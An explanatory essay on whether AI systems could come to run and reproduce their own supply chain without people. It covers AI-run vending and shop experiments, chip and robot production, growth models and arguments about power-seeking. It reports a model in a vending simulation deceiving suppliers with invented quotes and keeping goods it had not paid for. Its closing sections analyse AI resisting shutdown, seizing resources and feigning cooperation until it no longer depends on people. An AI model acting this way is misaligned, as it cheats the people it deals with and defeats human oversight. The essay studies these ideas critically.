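Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, tests whether models can earn money and manage people. In its simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500, a vending machine and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The table shows average results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

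| Model | Balance after a year | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |

All three models made many times what their computing cost, and GPT-6 Sol made over 130 times as much. A good strategy could make roughly $63,000, and each model made less than half of that. Some of them cheated their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol invented competing quotes and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. A real business that did this would eventually lose its suppliers.

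The simulation also provides customers, which Andon Labs' real shops have had trouble attracting. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company took a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 to an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude. By September, $60,000 was left and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

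A café in Stockholm has done no better under another agent, Mona. In May the café had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000, though Daily Sabah notes that much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's computing cost at least as much as the café took in. Cheaper computing wouldn't make the café profitable, because ten coffees a day don't cover a barista's wages.

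The shops also depend on people for more than carrying boxes. Andon Labs' founders helped Luna with the lease and permits, and the company legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna hired two people but scheduled nobody for opening day. It later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). One clerk said in an interview quoted by Slashdot that it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI keeps a checklist.

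In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude runs small kiosks in offices. The first version of the agent, called "Claudius", lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire it. Newer models and better software then made the business profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, but people could still manipulate the agent and it made legal mistakes. Anthropic says that a wide gap remains between a capable agent and a "completely robust" one. In December 2025, a Claude-run kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal* went broke after buying items including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish (Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*).

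An office kiosk is an easy business to run, with customers a few steps away and no shop rent. These results suggest that a model can already pay for its computing in a favourable setting, but can't yet do so reliably in an ordinary one. Some of the shops may also be running on older models, since Luna, for example, started on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### From the running model to the mine

Globaia's *AI Backbone* (2026) traces the physical chain behind AI, from mines and chip plants to data centres and cables. An accompanying map marks about 400 sites, though Globaia doesn't say how many people work at them. People do different jobs in each part of the chain, and machines have taken over much more of the work in some parts than in others.

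Running the model is the most automated part. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults interrupted the training about once every three hours. Software restarted it without human help nearly every time. But most of the faults came from hardware, and technicians had to replace the broken parts. Technicians also maintain the pumps, fans and power supplies that keep a data centre running.

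A data centre that loses grid power stops at once unless it has its own supply. Many have diesel generators, usually with enough fuel for a day or two. Power companies control much of the grid by computer, but crews still repair fallen lines, service turbines and deliver fuel. Solar panels with batteries need no fuel, though their electronics eventually fail.

Existing chips could last for years, but a growing AI population would need new ones. In a modern chip plant, vehicles on overhead rails carry silicon wafers between machines, and software routes each wafer. Lee expects that most of the routine work in these plants is already automatic, and that people are there largely because machines break down or need adjusting. A visitor might therefore see very few people on the factory floor, but the plant could not run without them.

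The machines inside the plant are even harder to make. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, a company in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, makes them. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, which come from a large network of suppliers. ASML sells only a few dozen a year, so it has much less reason than a carmaker to automate assembly.

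The supply chain starts with mines. Those at Spruce Pine in North Carolina supply most of the very pure quartz for the containers in which chipmakers melt silicon. In 2024, Hurricane Helene stopped production there until crews restored power and cleared the roads. Mining can be highly automated. Some iron-ore mines in Western Australia have used driverless trucks for more than a decade, and driverless trains take the ore to port. But mechanics still maintain the trucks, and all the other materials have to travel between continents on ships with human crews.

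Every level needs repair, and repair is hard to automate because each breakdown can be different. While a factory robot repeats one movement thousands of times, a repair robot might have to find a leak behind a panel, remove a rusted bolt, and improvise when the spare part doesn't fit.

### How much of itself a factory can make

In the late 1940s, von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. The machine needs a description of itself, but a description that had to include itself would never end. Von Neumann solved this by using the description twice. The machine first follows it as instructions for building a new machine, then copies it without interpreting it and gives the new machine the copy. Living cells do something similar with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy before they divide.

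This explains how a machine can pass on its design, but von Neumann assumed that ready-made parts would be available for it to pick up. Engineers who study self-reproducing machines use the term "closure" for the share of its own needs, such as parts, energy and knowledge, that a system can meet.

In 1980, a team at a NASA summer study tried to design a factory for the Moon that would make its own parts. The factory, which NASA never built, would start from a "seed" of about 100 tonnes of equipment. Robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would separate out the useful elements, and workshops would turn these into parts for a second factory, all on solar power. The team estimated that the seed could copy itself in about a year while making 90 to 96 percent of what it needed. The rest, such as electronics and precision parts, would come from Earth.

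A factory with 95 percent closure by mass still needs 5 tonnes of imports for every 100 tonnes it builds. The table follows a 100-tonne factory that doubles in size every year.

| Year | New factory built | Imports at 95% closure | Imports at 99% closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 tonnes | 5 tonnes | 1 tonne |
| 2 | 200 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 2 tonnes |
| 3 | 400 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 4 tonnes |
| 4 | 800 tonnes | 40 tonnes | 8 tonnes |
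| 5 | 1,600 tonnes | 80 tonnes | 16 tonnes |

The imports double every year along with the factory, so their suppliers have to grow just as fast. Raising closure from 95 to 99 percent cuts imports by four fifths, but they return to the old level after a little more than two doublings. A factory that has stopped growing still needs imported parts to replace worn-out equipment. If a tenth of its equipment wears out each year, a 100-tonne factory with 95 percent closure needs half a tonne of imported parts a year.

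The missing 5 percent are also likely to be the hardest parts to make. A robot's frame weighs many kilograms and its control chip a few grams. A factory could make 99.9 percent of the robot by mass, but without the chip the robot can't move. Counting parts by mass therefore makes a system look much more independent than it is.

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, expects machines on another planet to become self-sufficient in stages. They would make heavy, simple things from local rock and import precision components, then slowly learn to make more of those components themselves. Potapov thinks this might be achievable in several decades to a century with much better robots. On Earth, machines could start with the factories people have already built, but they would have to learn to run them.

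The world economy has complete closure, since it takes in nothing from outside Earth except sunlight. Nobody knows how much smaller a closed industrial system could be and still make advanced chips. Clara Collier, who moderated the *Asterisk* debate, asked how anyone could separate the chips and energy that AI needs from the rest of the economy, when a chip plant depends on thousands of other products. Companies may have little reason to automate the production of some obscure ones. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of this work, much as language models learned many intellectual tasks at about the same time from one broad mix of training.

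### Hands, breakdowns and know-how

Lee doubts that robots are close to doing this. The human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely, and picking up an object without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Robots that can dance may still be bad at handling objects. Cotra replies that robots are probably limited more by their AI than by their bodies, as self-driving cars were. As she understands it, manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and better AI could make these robots more useful.

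Some recent evidence supports Cotra's view. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap under the control of Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic says the model is much better than its predecessors at controlling robots, even on tasks it had never trained for. In a simulated test with a two-armed robot, it also did better than most AI systems built specifically to control robots. But some repairs involve parts that are much harder to reach than a bottle cap on a table, such as a seized valve in a crawl space.

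A fairer test would have a skilled person operate the robot by remote control. If the person can use it to replace a cooling pump, the robot's body is good enough and the AI lacks only the skill. Otherwise, a smarter AI probably won't manage the job with that robot either. Lee concedes that clumsy hands might matter less if the robots were cheap and reliable, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

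Reliability is a problem even in factories. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a success rate of 96 percent. That rate is useful if somebody can deal with the other 4 percent. If a repair took 20 steps and the robot had a 96 percent chance of getting each one right, it would finish without a mistake only 44 percent of the time. A robot that can notice its mistakes and try again would do better.

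The robots break down too. Lee points out that a human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, while a robot might need a new elbow motor after a week. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours before something fails. If making and fitting a spare part takes 10 hours of robot labour, a tenth of all robot labour goes to repairs. If it takes 100 hours, the robots can only repair each other, and if it takes longer, the number of working robots shrinks. A self-sufficient population has to keep repair time well below 100 hours, because the robots also need time for mines, power stations and chip plants.

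Cotra replies that it matters whether engineers don't know how to build better bodies or haven't had enough reason to. If a company could make an excellent robotic hand for $100 million, experience making them might bring the price down, as it did with solar panels. Lee agrees that costs usually fall predictably as production grows, but says reliability is harder to predict. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 percent of cases correctly years before it was ready for widespread use.

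Robots with durable bodies would still have to know what to do. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves behind all the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because much of what the workers knew was tacit knowledge, learned on the job and rarely written down. A technician may know, for example, that a particular machine needs unusual settings to avoid a fault. The Stockholm café had a much simpler version of this problem when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). The baristas also had to explain that eggs would probably explode in the high-speed oven.

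Cotra answers that companies would have trained AI on this knowledge before people disappeared, because automating chip production would be very profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee questions whether automation would make chip plants much more productive, since their workers may not be what limits output.

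The experience of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips, gives some support to both of them. TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona plant by a year, citing a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and sent technicians from Taiwan. The plant is now making chips, so tacit knowledge can be transferred, but experts were there to pass it on. Trial and error would also be slow, because a wafer takes about three months to go through an advanced plant. An AI that had to wait for finished chips before each new attempt would get about four attempts a year, though it could learn something sooner by measuring the wafers during production.

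Lee's last objection concerns jobs scattered across the world. Somebody has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, and if a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1 percent of work its robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five workers. Doing so at each of the 400 sites on Globaia's map would take about 2,000 people, and the map leaves out most suppliers, power lines and roads. Lee expects companies to keep choosing cheap, specialized robots that do 95 to 99 percent of a job and paying people for the rest.

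General-purpose robots could eventually do that remaining work. But Cotra also thinks a superintelligent system might avoid the whole problem by directing people and ordinary robots in biological laboratories to produce tiny machines that copy themselves, perhaps out of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Bacteria show that something very small can make all its own parts, often within hours, but they don't show how to build one that can do the work of a data centre. Lee thinks the technology might take decades to develop even with very capable AI. This possibility is the hardest to assess because its supporters can't point to a prototype whose progress anyone could measure.

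Progress towards replacing people in the existing chain would be easier to measure. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to keep today's AI running, and wants researchers to map the whole chain and track how that number changes. She thinks the number could plausibly fall to thousands while millions of robots do most of the work. Lee disagrees because of the scattered jobs, but he isn't sure whether the minimum would be one million or a hundred million.

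## How faster software could lead to an economy run by machines

AI will depend on fewer people only if somebody pays for the machines that replace them. If better AI earns more money, companies could spend it on chips, power stations and robots, which make AI more capable and let it earn still more. This feedback is slower than the feedback within AI research, because people can copy a program in minutes but need years to build a power station. But it could continue after software research runs short of chips, because it produces more of them.

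Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop can run through a whole economy or a single company. It already exists in companies, where a better model brings in revenue that buys chips for the next one. They cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, though investors pay for part of that growth.

Human economies once had a similar loop. According to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, higher output used to support more people, who raised output further, so growth sped up over the centuries. When birth rates fell in the richer countries in the late 19th century, extra output no longer led to extra people, and growth settled at a steady rate. AI could restore the loop, because money can buy more machines even when it doesn't lead to more children.

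### Why weak loops can add up

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out when these loops make growth faster than exponential. The loops between fields of research and the loop through the economy must together be strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues apply this to AI. Leaving out data, their condition is:

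software loop + loop through training chips + loop through research chips > 1

Each term is the strength of a loop, meaning how much further gain a gain of 1 produces. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.6 and the two chip loops have a combined strength of 0.5. If only the software loop or only the chip loops were running, each gain would be smaller than the last. With all three running, a first gain of 1 leads to gains of 1.1, then 1.21, then 1.33. The gains grow because better software also earns money for chips, and extra chips also help researchers find better software.

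Earlier estimates give a rough idea of how strong the chip loops would have to be for the total to reach 1. The software loop is 0.56 if Anthropic's staff are right about their fourfold uplift. This calculation also assumes that the return to research is 1, that chips make up two thirds of research effort, and that the supply of chips responds fully to higher output. The total then reaches 1 if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises output by about 4 percent. With Greenblatt's lower estimate of uplift, each point would have to raise output by nearly 8 percent.

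The world economy is nowhere near this. The best score rises by about 14 points a year, so even at 4 percent a point, AI would have to raise output by more than 70 percent a year. A single AI company can get much closer. If its revenue triples while its models gain 14 points, its revenue grows by about 8 percent a point. But some of that revenue comes from customers who would have signed up anyway, and the calculation works only if the company can buy more chips without pushing up their price. When all the companies try to buy more chips at once, they bid up the price.

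Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation, based on recent AI trends, in which software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5 percent automated. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. Real growth would hit some limit first, as with the simpler formula for software, so the useful result is how little automation the other sectors needed. They find that bottlenecks don't change the outcome if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, which is a lot to assume. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Their model can have steady growth even when machines do nearly everything.

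### From software to robots

Better AI could also speed up the research needed for robots. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to achieve a century of technological progress in that time. They use a growth formula like the one for software, but with figures for the whole economy, where ideas get harder to find much faster than in software.

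Their conservative forecast is far above that. It assumes that training runs stop growing and that AI doesn't speed up its own development. Even so, in this forecast the research effort done by AI grows fivefold a year once it matches the human total. That is a ten-million-fold increase in ten years, enough for more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

The calculation assumes that more thinking can replace experiments, which it often can't. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug trials and shortages of laboratory equipment would slow progress, but think a century's worth in a decade is still more likely than not. A footnote describes a less favourable model, suggested by Philip Trammell, in which extra researchers soon can do nothing useful except wait for results. In that model, the same ten-million-fold increase raises productivity growth to about 20 percent a year, only a little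 above their target, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case is then no longer clear.

### Factories that build factories

An economy could also grow very fast without new ideas. A country can't easily double its output today by doubling its factories, because it would have nobody to work in the new ones. If robots did the work, factories could also make the robots needed to staff new factories.

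Trammell and Korinek, in a review of the economics of advanced AI, find that machines able to copy themselves would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions, while machines that only improve themselves might not. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, argue that the case for runaway feedback is stronger in industry than in software. Software research has to overcome new ideas getting harder to find, but twice as many mines, factories and robots can make twice as many goods using the old ideas, which is enough for exponential growth. If the larger population of AI systems then finds any improvements at all, growth speeds up until natural resources run short.

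The time one doubling takes is harder to estimate. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer two rough calculations. In the first, an automated factory takes two years to build another, and three quarters of the factories are making factories at any time. The number of factories therefore grows by 75% every two years and doubles in about two and a half. In the second, a $100,000 robot works five times as many hours as an employee who earns $50,000 a year, so it brings in $250,000 a year. It costs perhaps $25,000 a year to run and pays for itself in less than six months.

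The second calculation shows how quickly investors would want robots, but not how quickly anyone could build them. It also uses today's wages, which would fall if robots competed for most jobs.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses better data. It draws on US government tables of what 402 industries buy from each other, and on records of the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. A steel mill, for instance, needs machinery, and the machinery maker needs steel. Binder uses a method devised by John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself if robots and computers replaced every worker.

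| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Automated factories that take two years to build (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 2.5 years |
| Robots that pay for their own replacements (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | under 6 months |
| US production methods of 2017, nearly all output reinvested (Binder) | about 1 year |
| The same, with half of output reinvested (Binder) | 20 months |
| The same, without fossil fuels (Binder) | nearer 2 years than 1 |

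MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that a population of fruit flies can double its total weight in less than a week. This shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but nobody knows how to build a fruit fly, let alone one that does useful work.

Binder's figure assumes no new technology. A longer version of the work, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), tests the figure against several problems. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, and factories keep their present working hours, output doubles in just over two years. Worse ore makes little difference, since mining is only about 1 percent of output. Oil is a bigger problem, because a fourfold increase in the stock of buildings and machines would use up most of the remaining oil. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* adds that growth could be faster than the tables suggest, because companies chose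 today's methods to suit expensive workers and low interest rates.

The rates also describe an economy that has already reorganized to grow, whereas today's economy makes plenty of restaurant meals and very few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* follows this reorganization sector by sector, and Binder concludes that total production would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two more to double again.

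Because the tables count dollars, they may hide the input that is hardest to expand. One reader of Binder's first post thought that advanced chip production could easily be the bottleneck, and another gave memory chips as an example of such a shortage. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital needed, so spending more on them would hardly slow the rest, but accepted that the analysis might have missed a bottleneck inside a larger sector. Extra spending doesn't always raise output quickly, and a table of 402 industries would average a supplier as specialized as ASML with the other companies in its industry.

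In the podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse interviews Binder. The forum user who reposted it commented that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, because the calculation starts with robots that can already do every job.

### From 10,000 robots to 100 million

Suppose the world has 10,000 capable robots and a self-sufficient economy needs 100 million. The number of robots would have to grow 10,000-fold. That is about 13.3 doublings, which would take about 13 years at one doubling a year.

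Robots also wear out. If each one lasts two years, factories must replace half the stock every year before it can grow. With 100 million robots, factories would have to build 50 million replacements a year, about half the number of cars the world makes.

If robots build the robots, the yearly growth rate is:

growth = new robots built per existing robot − 1 / lifetime in years

The table shows how many years it takes to get from 10,000 to 100 million.

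| New robots per robot each year | No wear | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 2 years | Lasts 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 27 | never | stock shrinks |
| 1 | 13 | 14 | 23 | never |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 13 |

How fast robots can build more robots matters most. If each robot builds two more in a year, their number grows even if each lasts only one year. A robot that builds half of one a year and lasts two years only replaces itself. The rate has to account for all the work behind a robot, including mining, power generation and chipmaking as well as final assembly. If people still do an essential part of that work, their pace will limit how fast the number of robots can grow.

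Cost is less of an obstacle. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Binder expects full-sized ones to cost tens of thousands of dollars at the production volumes of cars. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more optimistic. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total ever installed. If robot prices fell at the same rate, 13 doublings would cut them by about 95 percent, from $100,000 to about $5,000. Binder's comparison with cars suggests the price would level off well above that, because of the cost of metal, motors and batteries.

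### Ten years or fifty

In their debate about self-sufficient AI, Cotra thinks it will more likely than not exist within ten years, while Lee puts the chance within twenty years at less than 10 percent. Lee's median estimate is about fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

To fit 13.3 doublings into ten years, the number of robots would have to double every nine months, compared with every 45 months over fifty years. Nine months is slightly faster than Binder's estimate for an economy that puts nearly everything into growth, and the ten-year schedule leaves no time to develop a good enough robot first. Cotra's date therefore depends on needing fewer robots, on AI finding much better ways to build them, or on a different technology such as tiny self-copying machines. She expects large gains in AI's general intelligence, and says her forecast relies on companies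 automating physical and intellectual work at the same time.

Lee thinks it would take ten to twenty years to go from the first robot that can match a person physically to 100 million of them. He starts from the example of Starship's small wheeled robots, which he saw delivering lunch at a university six years before the debate. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects maintenance costs and thin profit margins.

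Much of the gap comes from whether growth in the number of useful robots has already begun. That number starts in the thousands if Cotra is right that present humanoids mainly lack intelligence, but at zero if their bodies are inadequate.

Lee and Cotra agree on most of what would change their minds. Lee would expect an earlier date if the number of cheap, reliable humanoid robots grew fast. Cotra would expect a later one if general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next few years.

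### How fast companies would adopt it

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that how fast AI changes the economy depends more on the speed of adoption than on the speed of invention. Their argument would apply even if the robots were ready. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to rebuild them and reorganize the work. Lee's delivery robots are a small example of the same delay.

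Cotra replies that the AI industry will automate itself first, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to change. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, so they and their suppliers have a strong reason to automate chip plants and power stations. Binder adds that AI able to do any job would be easier to adopt than electric motors were, because adopting it would be more like hiring skilled workers than installing machinery. He thinks slow adoption could delay an industrial explosion by a few years but not prevent it.

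The reply works best for software. Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding in less than two years, but the suppliers of chips and power can't change that fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the lead time for a new power station or high-tech factory at one to three years, excluding permit delays. Chip plants also lose money whenever their machines stop, so their owners have good reason to let others try the robots first.

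Binder answers the objection about leftover human jobs by arguing that displaced workers can move into them. If people must still do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before running short of labour. Amdahl's law gives the same limit. The argument requires workers to have the right skills and be willing to move. For example, a former accountant might have to repair a lithography machine or live beside a mine in Chile. A 20-fold increase is also only a little over four doublings, after which growth slows unless AI has learned to do the remaining task.

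### Automation that pays for itself

Part of the money for automation comes from workers' savings, for example through pension funds. If machines take over jobs and wages fall, workers save less, and automation could undermine its own funding. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when it would no longer need their money. They call this point "breakaway", and the condition is:

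savings from the income of capital and AI labour ≥ investment needed to continue automating

Here AI labour means machines that do people's work but that somebody can own and multiply, like other capital. In the table's invented example, workers save 10 percent of their income and owners save 40 percent of theirs.

| | Before | After more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 98 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 43 |
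| Owners' income | 40 | 55 |
| Workers' savings | 6 | 4.3 |
| Owners' savings | 16 | 22 |
| Investment needed | 20 | 21 |

Before the change, the owners need 4 units of the workers' savings. Afterwards, they can pay for everything themselves, even though the economy is slightly smaller. Edhan and Hellman prove that this can happen in their model, because automation moves income towards the people whose savings fund further automation. Automation could therefore continue for a while without making the economy more productive.

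Breakaway doesn't have to make workers poorer. Building more machines lowers total wages if machines easily replace people, but raises them if machines and people mostly depend on each other. Total wages can also fall because there are fewer jobs, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. In the model, investors start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful, because they expect that usefulness to decline. Edhan and Hellman don't estimate when any of this might happen.

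In this model people own the machines and receive their income, so an economy that no longer needed workers would still be serving somebody.

An economy run by machines might not serve most people. Binder points out that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some power over them. Rulers who live on oil money can often ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. People could lose much of their influence this way even if the machines did exactly what their owners wanted.

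## Why a self-sufficient system might disregard human interests

The third claim in the old argument is that machines able to operate without people would disregard all human interests, even their owners'.

A self-sufficient AI system could disregard human interests without hating anyone. A company that floods a valley to make a reservoir has nothing against the beetles that live there, but it doesn't consider them when deciding where to put the dam. Sienicki and Sienicki call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question, because a system can do great harm without hostility or even consciousness. In this debate, a goal is an outcome that a system's choices tend to bring about, whether or not the system feels anything.

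Some arguments for indifference start from what such a system might want. Others start from what people lose when nobody needs their work.

### Intelligence and kindness

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the best-known argument that intelligence doesn't guarantee good motives:

1. Intelligence is skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends.
2. That skill can serve any end.
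3. So almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A superintelligent machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a system too simple to hold a complicated goal, or a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long.

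One objection is that a machine better than people at discovering truths would discover that harming people is wrong, and would then stop wanting to do it. *The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, many combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible.

The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, understanding morality would not be enough to make a system act morally. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view, however. Even if some beliefs can motivate, a stronger desire could override them. An agent might also be very good at planning but lack whatever ability moral insight requires. A con artist, for example, can understand how much a victim will suffer and use that understanding to choose a more effective lie.

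The reply about missing moral insight succeeds partly by definition, because Bostrom counts only planning and prediction as intelligence. A critic could answer that, in practice, a system that learns from human writing will pick up moral understanding, and perhaps moral motives too. That objection concerns which minds engineers are likely to build, while the thesis is only about which minds are possible. *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version, closer to engineering, which holds that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same is true of superintelligence.

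The thesis removes one reason for reassurance, but it gives no reason to expect a machine whose goal is to count grains of sand. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that an AI trained for a particular task seems more likely to have that task as its goal than to have a goal picked at random from all possible ones.

### Different goals, similar means

A harmless goal can still give a machine reasons to do harm. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, describes several "drives" that advanced AI systems will have unless their designers explicitly counteract them. In a conference talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Although that goal includes neither survival nor acquiring computers, the robot will resist being turned off, because then it could no longer play. It will also try to break into other machines,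 because more computing power would help it play better.

Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. His list of widely useful means includes surviving, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even an agent with a very limited goal might use a lot of resources. One whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more and more resources to check that it had counted correctly. Each check would add very little certainty, but if using resources had no downside for the agent, it would have no reason to stop.

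The argument that this endangers people needs several premises:

1. For a wide range of goals, an agent does better with more resources and less interference.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent will recognize this.
3. People use resources that the agent could use, and they might interfere with it.
4. Nothing else the agent values outweighs what it would gain by taking those resources or removing those people.
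5. Therefore, it will take the resources or remove the people when it can.

Self-sufficiency affects when a system can disregard human interests. If an agent that calculates pi killed people while it still needed them to replace its cooling pumps, its calculation would end. Bostrom warns that such an agent could cooperate with people while that produced more digits, then turn against them once it expected to produce more without them. We could therefore infer little about its later behaviour from its good behaviour while it depended on people.

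Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The claim that power would be useful to an agent is weaker than the claim that the agent will pursue it, and much weaker than the claim that the agent will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Only the last claim supports a prediction of catastrophe, and Thorstad finds that most arguments establish only that power would be useful.

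Whether an agent seeks resources also depends on how hard they are to get. Gallow notes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Bostrom similarly concedes that an agent may not find it worthwhile to gather resources if it has no easy way to do so, or if equally powerful rivals already hold them.

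### A theorem about power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument. It uses a finite Markov decision process, a simplified world with a fixed list of possible states. The agent's actions determine which state comes next, perhaps with some element of chance, and each state gives the agent a reward. The paper assumes that the agent behaves optimally, meaning it gets as much reward as anything in its position could.

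Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of ten states, one of which is "off", and cares only about its long-run average reward. Across all the ways to assign ten different rewards to these states, "off" gets the highest reward in 10 percent. In the other 90 percent, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

Turner and colleagues prove that, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour settling somewhere other than "off" as favour "off". When they write that "most" reward functions make an agent avoid shutdown, they are counting these rearrangements rather than the goals engineers would actually choose.

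They also define power as an agent's average ability to achieve different goals:

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V − R)

V is the most reward the agent can collect from its present state onwards. R is the reward for the present state, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. The discount rate γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The formula averages over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose between two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

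The theorem also applies to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most rearrangements of rewards therefore make avoiding the ghost optimal, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

Turner and colleagues caution that real agents see only part of their surroundings and that training rarely makes them optimal. They conjecture, but don't prove, that agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they say that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power in this sense disempowers other agents.

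*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later extended the results, which had assumed optimal behaviour, to many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing a setting can redirect the system towards different outcomes. According to Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the theory predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power only insofar as they actually optimize the reward used to train them.

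### Counting goals and training them

Thorstad shows that the counting can easily give the opposite answer if the single "off" state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it does things like count sheep. In the example with ten states, if 90 Dreamland states replace "off", the highest card lands in Dreamland in 90 of every 99 deals. Most rearrangements therefore favour going there, although the agent would be no more useful or dangerous than if it were switched off.

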